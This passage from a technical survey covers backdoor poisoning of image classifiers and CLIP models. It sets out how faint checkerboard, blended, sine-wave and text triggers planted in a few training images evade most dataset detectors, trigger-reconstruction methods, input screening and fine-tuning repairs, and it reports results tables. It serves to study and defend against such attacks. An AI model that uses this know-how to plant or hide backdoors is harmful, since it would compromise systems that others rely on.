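On CIFAR-10, a checkerboard added at strength 4/255 in training and 10/255 at test time worked as well as one added at 10/255 both times. The fainter pattern gives the training images a PSNR of about 36 dB instead of 28. Testing the network only at 4/255 would have given a success rate of 37% and underestimated the backdoor.

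At 1.5 times the usual strength, the checkerboard rarely fooled unpoisoned networks, succeeding 5.18% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on IN-100, so the strength of the test pattern alone doesn't explain its success on poisoned networks. Raising the test strength also didn't help when the network had never learned the trigger. Increasing the sine wave's test strength by half raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 0.36% to 0.37%.

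These results give a rough idea of how many images a stronger test trigger can replace. A single poisoned image tested at 15/255 did as well as 20 images tested at 10/255. The team's results for Transformers, which learned the checkerboard less readily, allow a similar comparison:

| Network | 20 images, test strength 10/255 | 20 images, 15/255 | 20 images, 20/255 | 100 images, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
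| CCT | 50.23% | 75.23% | 89.26% | 76.06% |
| ViT-Small | 35.77% | 58.73% | 79.63% | 53.58% |

For both Transformers, raising the trigger's test strength by half had about the same effect as using five times as many poisoned images. The p^(−1/4) curve implies the same tradeoff, since the fourth root of 5 is about 1.5. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the theory assumes false labels and a trigger that is strengthened in training as well as at test.

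The IN-100 results don't follow the curve. Going from 520 to 460 poisoned images should require a trigger only 3% stronger with learned features, or 6% with fixed ones. But 460 images with a trigger 50% stronger at test time still did worse than 520 images without the increase. Perhaps some of the five training runs at 460 images never learned the trigger, in which case strengthening it at test time would have helped only the other runs. The published averages don't show whether that happened.

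### What a faint training trigger means for a defender

An attacker who poisons the training set with a faint trigger can still use a stronger one later. Even if a trainer confirms that no training image differs from its original by more than 4 steps out of 255, the attacker could submit a picture with a change of 10. A defence that works only against changes as small as those in the training data would miss that attack.

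Inspection of the inputs, by people or software, limits how strong a trigger can be at test time. A guard watching a camera feed might notice a half-transparent cartoon, but a service that classifies uploaded files automatically may have nobody looking at them. Defenders therefore need separate assumptions about trigger strength in training and at test time, and a test of a defence should include triggers stronger than those used in training.

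If all the poisoned training images carry a strong pattern, the attacker will probably need a fairly strong one at test time too, which a check on inputs is more likely to detect. Finding only strong examples doesn't guarantee this, since the attacker may have mixed in faint ones that the search missed.

Removing most of the poisoned images may not prevent a backdoor. If a filter caught 19 of the 20 checkerboard images in CIFAR-10, the remaining one could still produce a backdoor that works about 74% of the time, or 96% with a stronger pattern at test time.

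## Can the poisoned images be found in the training set?

A trainer can use software to find suspicious images in a training set, delete them and train again. A detector's recall is the share of poisoned images that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Recall matters more, because a few missed images can be enough to plant a backdoor, while deleting a few hundred clean images from 50,000 does little harm.

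Several detectors find nearly all images with the standard blended picture or sine wave. Some of them fail when the trigger is weaker in the training images, and none of the detectors tested on the faint checkerboard worked.

Chen and colleagues tried an early check in 2017. They averaged all the training pictures, measured how far each picture's pixels were from that average, and removed the furthest 5%. This caught none of the poisoned images, but they tried it only on noisy copies of a single face and on faces with blended-in glasses, not on whole-image blends.

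Whole-image blends would probably have passed too. If m is the average picture, a blended picture differs from it by

λk + (1−λ)x − m = λ(k−m) + (1−λ)(x−m)

so it can never be further from the average than both the key k and the original x are. At a low blend ratio its distance is close to the original's, and blending can even move a picture closer to the average.

### What gives a poisoned image away

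Later detectors mostly compare features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers a trained network computes for an image in its later layers, before its final output. A backdoored network responds to the trigger, so poisoned images may have different features from clean images with the same label.

Activation clustering sorts the images in each class into groups with similar features. It works if the poisoned images form their own group. False labels make this likely, because the "airplane" class then contains both real airplanes and trucks that the network classifies as airplanes only because of the trigger. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* describes the method as focused on attacks with false labels. If the labels are true, all the images show airplanes, and the clean and poisoned groups may overlap.

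Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most, then flags the images that are furthest out along it. If hᵢ stands for an image's features, h̄ for the class average and v for that direction, the image's score is

(v·(hᵢ − h̄))²

This works only if the poisoned images cause much of the variation. Suppose they make up a share p of the class and the trigger moves their features by a distance s. That adds

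p(1−p)s²

to the variance in the trigger's direction. For this to match the largest ordinary variance in the class, s must be about 2.1 standard deviations if a third of the class carries the trigger, and 3.3 if a tenth does. If only 20 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplanes carry it, s must be about 16. Rare poisoned images can therefore escape this method even if the trigger changes their features a great deal.

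Beatrix uses products of pairs of features to measure how features occur together, because a poisoned image may have an ordinary value for each feature but an unusual combination of values. The trainer supplies some clean images from each class for comparison, and Beatrix tests whether a class looks like a mixture of two populations.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) picks out the images with the lowest error early in training, because networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn what pictures show. It leaves these images out of further training, then trains the network to increase its error on them so that it forgets the trigger. Wu and colleagues found that the difference in learning speed grows with the blend ratio and the poisoning rate, so faint or rare triggers should be harder to catch this way.

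*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) tracks how each image affects the network's weights during training. The method is designed for clean-label attacks, and it works if poisoned images affect the weights differently from images that the trainer knows to be clean.

### Results on the standard triggers

*RPP* (2026) compares several detectors on the blended picture, the sine wave and the optimised *Narcissus* trigger. The table gives recall followed by the false-alarm rate, both in percent.

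| Detector | Blended picture | Sine wave | *Narcissus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.4 / 5.7 | 78.9 / 10.4 | 9.3 / 26.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 91.8 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 20.1 | 12.1 / 8.5 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 90.2 / 10.3 | 85.1 / 8.3 | 1.8 / 2.8 |
| Confusion training | 95.2 / 6.3 | 92.0 / 19.6 | 22.1 / 17.5 |
| ASSET | 83.1 / 16.0 | 86.7 / 20.0 | 92.1 / 4.3 |

Confusion training adds clean images with deliberately wrong labels to the training data. The wrong labels stop the network from learning what ordinary pictures show, but it can still learn the trigger, so the images it continues to fit well are suspicious. ASSET uses known clean images to train a network so that poisoned images should have an unusually high error.

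All five detectors found most of the blended pictures. Four of them had lower recall on images with the sine wave. Those images keep their true labels, so training does less to make the network treat them differently from clean images. Only ASSET worked against *Narcissus*. That trigger strengthens the features a network uses to recognize birds in pictures of birds, which may be why detectors based on features or learning speed miss it.

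In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared their detector, SCR, with eight others. They poisoned 1% of the whole training set in each test below.

| Detector | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Blended, CIFAR-100 | Blended, Tiny ImageNet | Sine wave, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 96.2 / 4.7 | 76.8 / 3.6 | 48.1 / 5.5 | 99.4 / 2.7 |
| SPECTRE | 99.8 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 0.8 | 50.8 / 0.5 | 99.8 / 0.0 |
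| AGPD | 97.8 / 0.0 | 99.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 100 / 11.6 |
| Confusion training | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.1 | 99.8 / 0.6 | 99.4 / 3.3 |
| SCR | 100 / 1.1 | 100 / 0.6 | 100 / 0.2 | 100 / 1.7 |

Confusion training and SCR found more than 99% of the poisoned images in all four tests. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, did well only on CIFAR-10, although the team gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. Class size probably explains this, because a method that looks for outliers has trouble when poisoned images make up half of a class or more. In CIFAR-100, 1% of the training set is 500 images, as many as the target class normally contains. In Tiny ImageNet, 1% is 1,000 images, twice the normal size of the class.

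SCR requires 30 clean images per class. For each training image, it finds the weighted average of the clean images' features that is closest to the image's features, and subtracts it. The remainder is the part of the image's features that the clean images don't account for. If many images in one class have similar remainders, and this similarity is much stronger than in other classes, SCR flags the images in that class that show it most strongly.

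SCR must check classes first, because skipping that step raised its average false-alarm rate from less than 2% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the image collection. When the step was included, SCR flagged nothing in training sets that contained no poisoned images.

On CIFAR-10 with the blended trigger, SCR found all 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 550 clean ones. If all of those clean images came from the target class, that class lost about one in nine of its clean images. Retraining on the remaining data reduced the average success rate of the attacks tested to below 1% on all three collections, and average clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

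### The variance-based defence, step by step

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* proposes a method that needs no clean images and tries to recover the trigger itself. It has seven steps:

1. The trainer trains very small networks on the suspect data. These have only one or two convolutional layers, so they classify ordinary pictures poorly but can memorise a simple trigger. In each class, the 20 images that a small network classifies correctly with the most confidence become the suspects.
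2. The trainer finds the pixel that most affects the small network's answer on the suspects. If its effect on the suspects differs clearly from its effect on the least confident images in the class, the class may contain poisoned images.
3. The trainer keeps the pixels that strongly affect the answer and vary little among the suspects. The average values of those pixels form a candidate trigger.
4. The trainer puts the candidate on pictures from other classes. If the small network doesn't assign enough of them to the suspicious class, the trainer drops the candidate.
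5. The trainer teaches another small network to recognise the candidate, using pictures with and without it at random blend ratios from 0.1 to 1. This network sees maps of how much each pixel affects the first network's answer, not the pictures themselves.
6. The second network checks the training images and flags those that seem to contain the trigger.
7. The trainer trains a new network without the flagged images, or uses them to repair the poisoned one.

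Step 3 suits small patches better than whole-image blends. An opaque patch gives its pixels the same values in every poisoned picture, so their variance is zero. Blending multiplies the variance by (1−λ)², which is 0.81 at λ = 0.1 and 0.25 at λ = 0.5, so a blended patch shows up as an area of unusually low variance. If the blend covers the whole picture at one ratio, the variance falls by the same factor everywhere. The method rescales its variance map to run from 0 to 1, which removes that factor and leaves the map as it would be without the trigger. Step 3 then depends on how the pixels affect the classifier's answer.

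In the tests, 10% of the training images carried a trigger. The table gives the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned). An F1 score of 100% means the detector flagged every poisoned image and no clean ones. SCAn, included for comparison, tests whether the features of a class fit two groups better than one.

| Blend ratio | Collection | Variance-based defence | Anti-backdoor learning | SCAn |
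|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 68.6% | 92.8% |
| 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 84.4% | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.1% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| 0.2 | Tiny ImageNet | 93.6% | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | Tiny ImageNet | 98.1% | 92.0% | 92.3% |

These scores are averages over six triggers, and only one of them, a large Hello Kitty, spans the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the defence must have scored at least 60% on that trigger at λ = 0.1 and at least 81% at λ = 0.2, even if it scored 100% on the five small ones. On Tiny ImageNet at λ = 0.1, the average is low enough that the defence could have scored zero on the large trigger.

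The paper gives separate scores for each trigger only at full opacity. The defence scored more than 99.8% for the large cartoon on both collections, but a fully opaque cartoon is not a faint trigger. Anti-backdoor learning scored 55% for the cartoon on CIFAR-10, compared with 82% to 90% for the small triggers. AGPD scored zero for the cartoon on Tiny ImageNet, where it also missed every blended picture in the SCR comparison.

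CIFAR-10 also contained about 5,000 poisoned images, far more than the 20 good suspects per class that step 1 needs. If an attacker poisoned only 20 images, the small networks would have to rank nearly all of them above thousands of clean ones. The blend ratios in step 5 also start at 0.1, whereas Chen and colleagues blended the cartoon into training images at 0.02 and 0.05.

The method did worse when the attacker made every class a target. With small triggers at λ = 0.1, it scored 56% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Tiny ImageNet.

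### Weaker triggers in the training set

Lin and colleagues tested three detectors on strong and weak versions of the same triggers, with 5% of the training set poisoned. The weak versions still produced working backdoors, because a network that has learned a faint trigger usually responds to a stronger one at test time.

| Detector and measure | Trigger | Strong in training | Weak in training | Attack success with weak training trigger |
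|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, separation score | Blended | 0.61 at λ = 0.3 | 0.14 at λ = 0.07 | 98.95% |
| Activation clustering, separation score | Sine | 0.46 at Δ = 20 | 0.24 at Δ = 10 | 96.51% |
| Spectral signatures, recall | Blended | 88.00% at λ = 0.3 | 53.68% at λ = 0.07 | 94.14% |
| Spectral signatures, recall | Sine | 83.28% at Δ = 18 | 64.20% at Δ = 10 | 96.51% |
| Anti-backdoor learning, recall | Blended | 95.04% at λ = 0.3 | 0.28% at λ = 0.05 | 94.12% |
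| Anti-backdoor learning, recall | Sine | 75.40% at Δ = 20 | 11.00% at Δ = 10 | 96.51% |

The separation score, usually called the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the groups are further apart. Lin and colleagues judged that activation clustering had failed on a patch trigger when its score dropped to 0.15. By that standard, it also failed on the weak blended picture, but the result for the weak sine, 0.24, is less clear.

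Anti-backdoor learning had the steepest drop. On CIFAR-10, where 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, it found only seven of the weakly blended images. Wu and colleagues' finding would predict such a drop, but the result doesn't show that faint triggers hamper anti-backdoor learning more than spectral signatures, because the two methods were tested on different weak blends.

Spectral signatures found more than half of the weakly blended images but missed about 1,160. It found 88% of the strongly blended images, but the 300 it missed were about twice as many as Tajalli and colleagues needed for a working backdoor. The tests measured recall but not false alarms, so it is unclear how many clean images these detectors would wrongly flag.

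### When poisoned images don't form a group

Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that poisoned images don't have to be separate from clean ones in feature space. Their blended attack adds "cover" images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The trigger then no longer perfectly predicts the target class, and the features of the poisoned images stay closer to those of clean ones.

The SCR comparison tested this attack on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and another 1% used as cover images. Beatrix found 40.8% of the poisoned images, down from 96.2% with the ordinary blend. Confusion training found none, down from 100%, and SCAn couldn't identify the poisoned class. AGPD and SCR still found 97.0% and 98.6% of the poisoned images, so some feature-based methods still work against this attack.

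Results vary widely between experiments. Confusion training found 98.6% of the poisoned images when Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-100. In *RPP*, it found 86.7%, and activation clustering found 88.0%, even though it relies directly on poisoned images separating from clean ones. So although Qi and colleagues showed that a trainer can't count on this separation, it may still occur in practice.

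### Twenty poisoned images in 50,000

Yang and colleagues also tested detectors against their checkerboard trigger. They used the same settings as in their main attack tests, with 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 520 in IN-100.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: recall | False alarms | IN-100: recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 15% | 0% | 19% |
| Confusion training | 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
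| ASSET | 25.0% | 38.53% | 11.21% | 25.67% |
| PoisonSpot | 5% | 73.84% | | |

Every detector in the table flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. PoisonSpot flagged one of the 20 poisoned images and almost three quarters of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 15 of the 20. Many clean images had high suspicion scores, between 0.4 and 0.95 out of 1, so the poisoned images didn't stand out. PoisonSpot also needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory on CIFAR-10, and the team couldn't run it on IN-100.

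Beatrix and SCAn score whole classes and treat a score above about 7.4 as a sign of poisoning. Beatrix scored the target class 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on IN-100, and SCAn scored it 0.48 and 0.31, so neither flagged it. FLARE, which groups images by features from many layers, found none of the poisoned images in either dataset, though it had found 97.8% of the ordinary blended pictures on CIFAR-10 in the SCR comparison.

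After anti-backdoor learning, the attack still succeeded 97.63% of the time on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.24% to 91.37%. The network's error on poisoned images was similar to or higher than its error on clean ones, so the method discarded clean images instead.

Spectral signatures found none of the 520 poisoned images on IN-100, although they made up 40% of the target class. By the calculation above, a shift of about two standard deviations should be enough for the method to work at that proportion, so the small number of poisoned images can't be the whole explanation. A faint pattern on a correctly labelled picture probably changes its features very little, because the network already recognises what the picture shows. The team's plots support this for CIFAR-10, where poisoned and clean images largely overlapped. On IN-100, the two groups occupied somewhat different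 regions, but without a clear gap.

The researchers who designed the attack ran these tests, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence that the detectors can't be adjusted to find it. SCR is an obvious detector to include in such a test. Five researchers worked on both SCR and the checkerboard, but the twelve attacks in their SCR comparison don't include the checkerboard. The sine-wave images that SCR found made up 10% of their class, whereas the 20 checkerboard images make up 0.4% of theirs.

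## Can the backdoor be found or removed once the model is trained?

People who download a trained network usually don't have its training set to search, and anyone who has the set may miss the faint triggers in it. Both can still examine the network, screen the pictures people submit to it, or retrain the network slightly to try to erase the backdoor. Some repairs work well against the standard blended picture and sine wave, but the faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues got past almost every defense they tried.

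### Reconstructing the trigger

In most backdoored networks, the same fixed change to a picture of any class makes the network label it as the target class. Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, treats each class in turn as the possible target and looks for the smallest such change. The defender needs the network and some clean pictures, but doesn't need to know which class the attacker chose.

For a candidate class t, the method mixes a pattern k into every clean picture x through a mask m, whose values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1:

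x′ = (1−m)x + mk

The method adjusts m and k to minimise

Σₓ L(f(x′), t) + c Σᵢ mᵢ

The first sum is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to class t. The second sum, weighted by a constant c, is small when the mask is faint or covers little of the picture. The mask's L1 norm is the total of its values.

The defender then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the others. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes an anomaly index for this, which is the distance between the smallest mask norm and the median norm, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a class's norm from the median). An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the median is 60 and the typical distance is 5, a smallest norm of 15 gives an index of 6.1, and a smallest norm of 50 gives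 1.3.

The same paper states that a network above this threshold is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but that doesn't follow. If the norms of a clean network followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. About one in five clean ten-class networks would then have at least one class past the threshold.

### Why a small mask suits patches

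A mask for a 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 values, and its norm here is their sum. An opaque patch of three by three pixels needs a value of 1 at nine pixels, so its norm is 9. A blend at λ = 0.2 needs a value of 0.2 everywhere, which gives a norm of 205. On mid-grey, a checkerboard that adds or subtracts 10 at each pixel has the same effect as blending in a black-and-white pattern with a mask value of 0.078 everywhere, which gives a norm of 80.

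The formula can therefore express the blended trigger exactly, but the penalty on the mask steers the search away from it. Even a perfect reconstruction may not look suspicious, because clean classes also have masks that work. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger with near-perfect success for a clean class. It also points out that imitation reflections barely change how a picture looks but have a large norm, so an attack using them can escape detection even if the defender reconstructs the trigger.

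These norms describe the attacker's trigger, but the network may also respond to a smaller part of it. That could be why Neural Cleanse has had mixed results with whole-image triggers. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested it as a repair method, in which the defender retrains the network to classify pictures correctly even when they contain the reconstructed trigger. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the blended attack's success rate only from 97.71% to 84.31%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, so the method did change the network, but the reconstructed trigger was evidently a poor substitute for the real one.

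After Neural Cleanse was applied, the sine-wave attack's success rate stayed at 97.87% and clean accuracy changed by only 0.01 points, probably because the defense flagged no class and left the network unchanged. On Tiny ImageNet, however, Neural Cleanse cut the blended attack's success rate to 0.04%, so whole-image triggers don't always survive this defense.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse detected its hard-to-see triggers when they worked on pictures of every class. Neural Cleanse missed attacks meant to turn one source class into one target class, with anomaly indices between 1.22 and 1.80. It searches for a single pattern that works on all the other classes, which these attacks didn't use.

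The checkerboard works on every class, but Neural Cleanse missed it too, with an anomaly index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on IN-100. Yang and colleagues attribute the miss to the method's penalty on mask size. They also tried DeBackdoor, which doesn't favor small masks and searches by trial and error within a chosen type of trigger, in this case invisible added patterns. The best pattern it found for the true target class succeeded 7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on IN-100, below the roughly 90% needed to flag a network.

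### Are faint training triggers easier to reconstruct?

In their study of mismatched trigger strengths, Lin and colleagues report that weaker training triggers are easier to reconstruct. If so, an attacker who keeps the trigger faint in the training images would make the backdoor easier to find once the network is trained. But the experiments used only square patches of different opacities, so the result may not hold for whole-image triggers.

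Their evidence from Neural Cleanse is also weak. The anomaly index averaged 70 for a patch at 50% opacity and 30 for an opaque one, but the 70 has an error range of ±59, and both averages are far above the detection threshold of 2. In a second set of runs, the index peaked at 70% opacity instead.

FeatureRE, which reconstructs triggers using the network's internal features, detected backdoors from patches at 40% and 50% opacity but missed those from opaque patches. It also flagged networks trained with patches at 20% opacity, which the team elsewhere calls too weak to plant a backdoor. Some of its apparent detections of faint triggers may therefore be false alarms.

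### Detectors that don't use a mask

In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues point out that reconstruction methods assume a particular way of applying the trigger, such as a patch or an added pattern, and may fail if the attacker used another. Their own detector doesn't reconstruct the trigger at all. Starting from several random inputs, it searches for the input that gives each class the largest possible margin:

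margin = score of the class − highest score of any other class

A backdoor tends to give the target class an unusually large maximum margin, which is the most that the class's score can exceed every other class's score on any input. The defender needs no clean images to search for that input, because it doesn't have to look like a picture. The defender then sets aside the class with the largest margin, fits a distribution to the other classes' margins, and flags the network if a margin as large as the one set aside would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues say this works only if the attack has a sufficiently high success rate.

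The checkerboard's high success rate on CIFAR-10 should have met that condition, yet the target class's margin was 5.03, within the range of 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes. The test gave a p-value of 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100, far above the 0.05 threshold. True labels may partly explain this, because training on them does less to push the target's score unusually high.

Yang and colleagues also tested BTI-DBF, which trains a generator to separate a picture's ordinary content from features that might belong to a trigger. If the method works, the network should assign most of the generated pictures to the target class. With the checkerboard trigger, the network spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. The team suggests that the method works only when the trigger and the content occupy different parts of the picture, and the checkerboard overlaps with the content everywhere.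 Blended pictures and sine waves also overlap with the content everywhere, but this test didn't include them.

A third detector, BARBIE, works backwards from the network's internal features and checks whether one class dominates. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 2% of the networks with a checkerboard backdoor and 7.3% of the clean ones.

### Screening pictures as they arrive

A defender can also check each submitted picture without changing the network. STRIP overlays the picture with many clean ones and runs each mixture through the network. The predictions for an ordinary photograph should vary with the overlaid picture, but a strong trigger should produce the target class almost every time. An input whose predictions hardly vary is therefore suspicious.

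The overlay also weakens the trigger. If the two pictures mix in equal parts, a cartoon blended in at λ = 0.3 makes up only 15% of the result. A network trained on a strong trigger may not respond to one this faint, in which case the triggered picture behaves like a clean one.

Scale-Up multiplies all the pixel values by several factors and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. The prediction should stay the same more often for a triggered picture than for a clean one. Clipping could be a problem for whole-image triggers. Multiplying by three turns every value of 85 or more into 255, so a sine wave with Δ = 20 on a mid-grey background disappears into solid white, while an opaque black-and-white patch would survive.

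Lin and colleagues tested both methods on networks trained with strong triggers, including blended pictures and sine waves, and varied the test strength. They scored the detectors by AUC, the chance that a random triggered picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the attacks, they found that weakening the test trigger hurt the detectors faster than it hurt the attack. The paper plots the results for blended pictures and sine waves as curves and gives exact figures only for a square patch:

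| Patch opacity at test | Attack success | STRIP, AUC | Scale-Up, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 | 91.62% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

An attacker can make the attack much harder to detect by accepting a slightly lower success rate. Training on a faint trigger and testing with a strong one works against this, because the stronger trigger makes the submitted pictures easier to detect.

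IBD-PSC applies a similar idea to the network by scaling up some of its internal values. It flags pictures for which the network stays confident in its original answer. On CIFAR-10, it caught 2.7% of pictures with the checkerboard and wrongly flagged 5.15% of clean ones.

### Half the triggers and far too many alarms

FREAK did better against the checkerboard. It looks for triggers made of fine, rapidly alternating detail. To do this, it slightly changes the strength of different spatial frequencies in the picture, measures how the network's top score reacts, and compares that reaction with the normal range from 160 clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, it caught 49.05% of the triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones.

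At these rates, FREAK would be of little use where triggers are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 pictures, of which 100 carry the checkerboard. FREAK would catch about 49 of them and raise about 13,800 false alarms among the 99,900 clean pictures. About one flagged picture in 280 would have a trigger, compared with one in 1,000 before screening. If the service rejected every flagged picture, it would turn away about one clean picture in seven, and the attacker could try again with another photograph.

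On IN-100, FREAK detects 30.08% of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 6.79% of clean ones. At those rates, if it screened 100 triggered pictures and 100,000 clean ones, it would catch about 30 attacks and raise about 6,800 false alarms. With the CIFAR-10 detection rate and the same mix of pictures, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05% for half of the flagged pictures to be real attacks.

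### Cleaning the picture first

A defender could also alter every picture before the network classifies it, to weaken any trigger. Strong blurring reduced the checkerboard's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. But a checkerboard of two-by-two blocks, planted with 100 poisoned images instead of 20, still succeeded 51% to 71% of the time after the same blurring.

Yang and colleagues then gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the defender already knew the pattern. If q is a checkerboard of +1 and −1, the defender measures how much of it a picture x contains,

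c = (x·q) / (q·q)

and subtracts cq from the picture. Success fell to 50.04% on CIFAR-10 and 53.30% on IN-100. Doubling the test strength brought it back up to 89.19% and 84.58%.

These results are surprising. Adding 10q to a picture raises c by exactly 10, so the subtraction should remove the whole trigger, whatever its strength. Clipping in very dark or very bright areas can leave traces of the pattern, but it isn't clear that such traces could explain why half of the attacks succeed.

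### Repair by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which here means training the existing network a little further on clean pictures, often fails to remove a blended trigger because the network already classifies those pictures correctly. With little error left to correct, the training barely changes the weights.

Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, makes fine-tuning disturb those weights more:

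minimise over w the largest value of L(w + e), with ‖e/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

Here w is the network's weights, L is the error on clean pictures and e is a temporary change to the weights. Dividing e by |w| allows larger changes to larger weights, and ρ limits the total. At each step, the method finds the temporary change that raises the error most, then updates the weights to reduce the error with that change applied. This keeps the network accurate while pushing it away from solutions that depend on a few large weights.

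The table shows how several repairs affected a network trained on CIFAR-10. The defender had 5% of the clean data, or 2,500 pictures. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | Blended: success | Blended: clean accuracy | Sine: success | Sine: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.71 | 93.44 | 97.87 | 84.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.22 | 92.48 | 5.74 | 90.47 |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 55.04 | 92.09 | 6.60 | 90.05 |
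| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 57.38 | 93.00 | 97.24 | 83.87 |
| Fine-pruning | 8.32 | 92.57 | 7.06 | 90.81 |
| i-BAU | 6.00 | 88.24 | 1.32 | 85.87 |
| FT-SAM | 4.91 | 92.44 | 0.80 | 91.16 |

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate the most for both triggers, but it also lowered the blended network's clean accuracy by one point. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then fine-tunes the network, reduced the success rate almost as much.

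The sine wave probably looks easier to remove here than it usually would be. Before repair, that network's clean accuracy was nine points below the blended network's, as would happen if every training image of the target class had carried the wave and the network couldn't recognise the class without it. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 while keeping the true labels, at the rate Zhu and colleagues used for the blended trigger, would cover the whole class. Clean pictures of that class would then give fine-tuning a large error to correct. An attack that left most of the class clean would give it a much smaller error to correct.

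Repair with FT-SAM hardly affected the checkerboard trigger, whose success rate fell from 95.72% to 94.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.76% to 83.51% on IN-100. ANP, which removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, left the CIFAR-10 rate at 95.51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the response to the checkerboard is spread over many features instead of being concentrated in a few large or sensitive neurons. They infer this from the failed repairs and didn't trace the response through the network.

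### Stripes, triangles and text in CLIP

Retraining from scratch is rarely an option for CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with descriptions, because the original version was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) planted backdoors by further training CLIP on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 of them poisoned, so that pictures with a trigger would match "banana". They then tested repairs that use 250,000 clean pairs.

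An earlier repair, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes the model on heavily altered copies of clean pictures and captions. It works fairly well against random-noise triggers, probably because noise is among the alterations. The team therefore tried other blended triggers: coloured one-pixel stripes, low-contrast triangles and the word "Watermarked". When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's alterations, it could remove the stripe backdoor but still not the text one.

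Their own method, PAR, doesn't depend on guessing the trigger. CLIP turns each picture and caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. PAR pushes the embeddings of clean pictures and captions away from those the poisoned model gave them, while ordinary CLIP training keeps matching pictures and captions together:

minimise L_CLIP − L_PERT

L_PERT is the squared distance between the new and old embeddings, averaged over pictures and captions. PAR stops pushing them apart once L_PERT passes 2.15. This is a large change, because all embeddings have length 1 and a squared distance of 2 would already put the new embedding at a right angle to the old one.

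The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on ImageNet classification. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 are two versions of CLIP's image network, and ViT-B/32 is a Transformer.

| Trigger | Blend ratio | ResNet-50: before | CleanCLIP | PAR | ViT-B/32: before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.2 | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stripes | 0.03 | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
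| Triangles | 0.15 | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Text | 0.5, on the letters only | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

The striped trigger changes no pixel value by more than 8 steps, yet it worked almost every time before repair. PAR removed it almost completely. Triangles and text were harder to remove, especially from the Transformer. Both repairs lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

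How well a repair seems to work also depends on the task used to test it. After PAR, the triangles still triggered the backdoor 15.9% of the time when the Transformer classified ImageNet pictures. When the same model searched for captions to match photographs, the target appeared among the top five results 91.5% of the time. A top-five test is easier for the attacker to pass, but someone who checked only classification would have thought this backdoor was mostly gone.

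Stronger attempts at removal can eliminate more of the backdoor but lower the model's accuracy. Singh and colleagues also replaced the real clean data with 250,000 computer-generated pictures and captions, which cut the text trigger's success rate on the Transformer to 5.9%. Clean accuracy fell to 49.5%, about ten percentage points below the poisoned model's.

### When the original trigger no longer works

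Researchers usually judge a repair by how often the original trigger still succeeds. Abad and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because other changes to a picture may activate the same backdoor. To look for them, they first average the network's features over triggered pictures and over clean ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, which shows how the trigger moves a picture inside the network. For each new picture x, they then search for a small change δ that maximises

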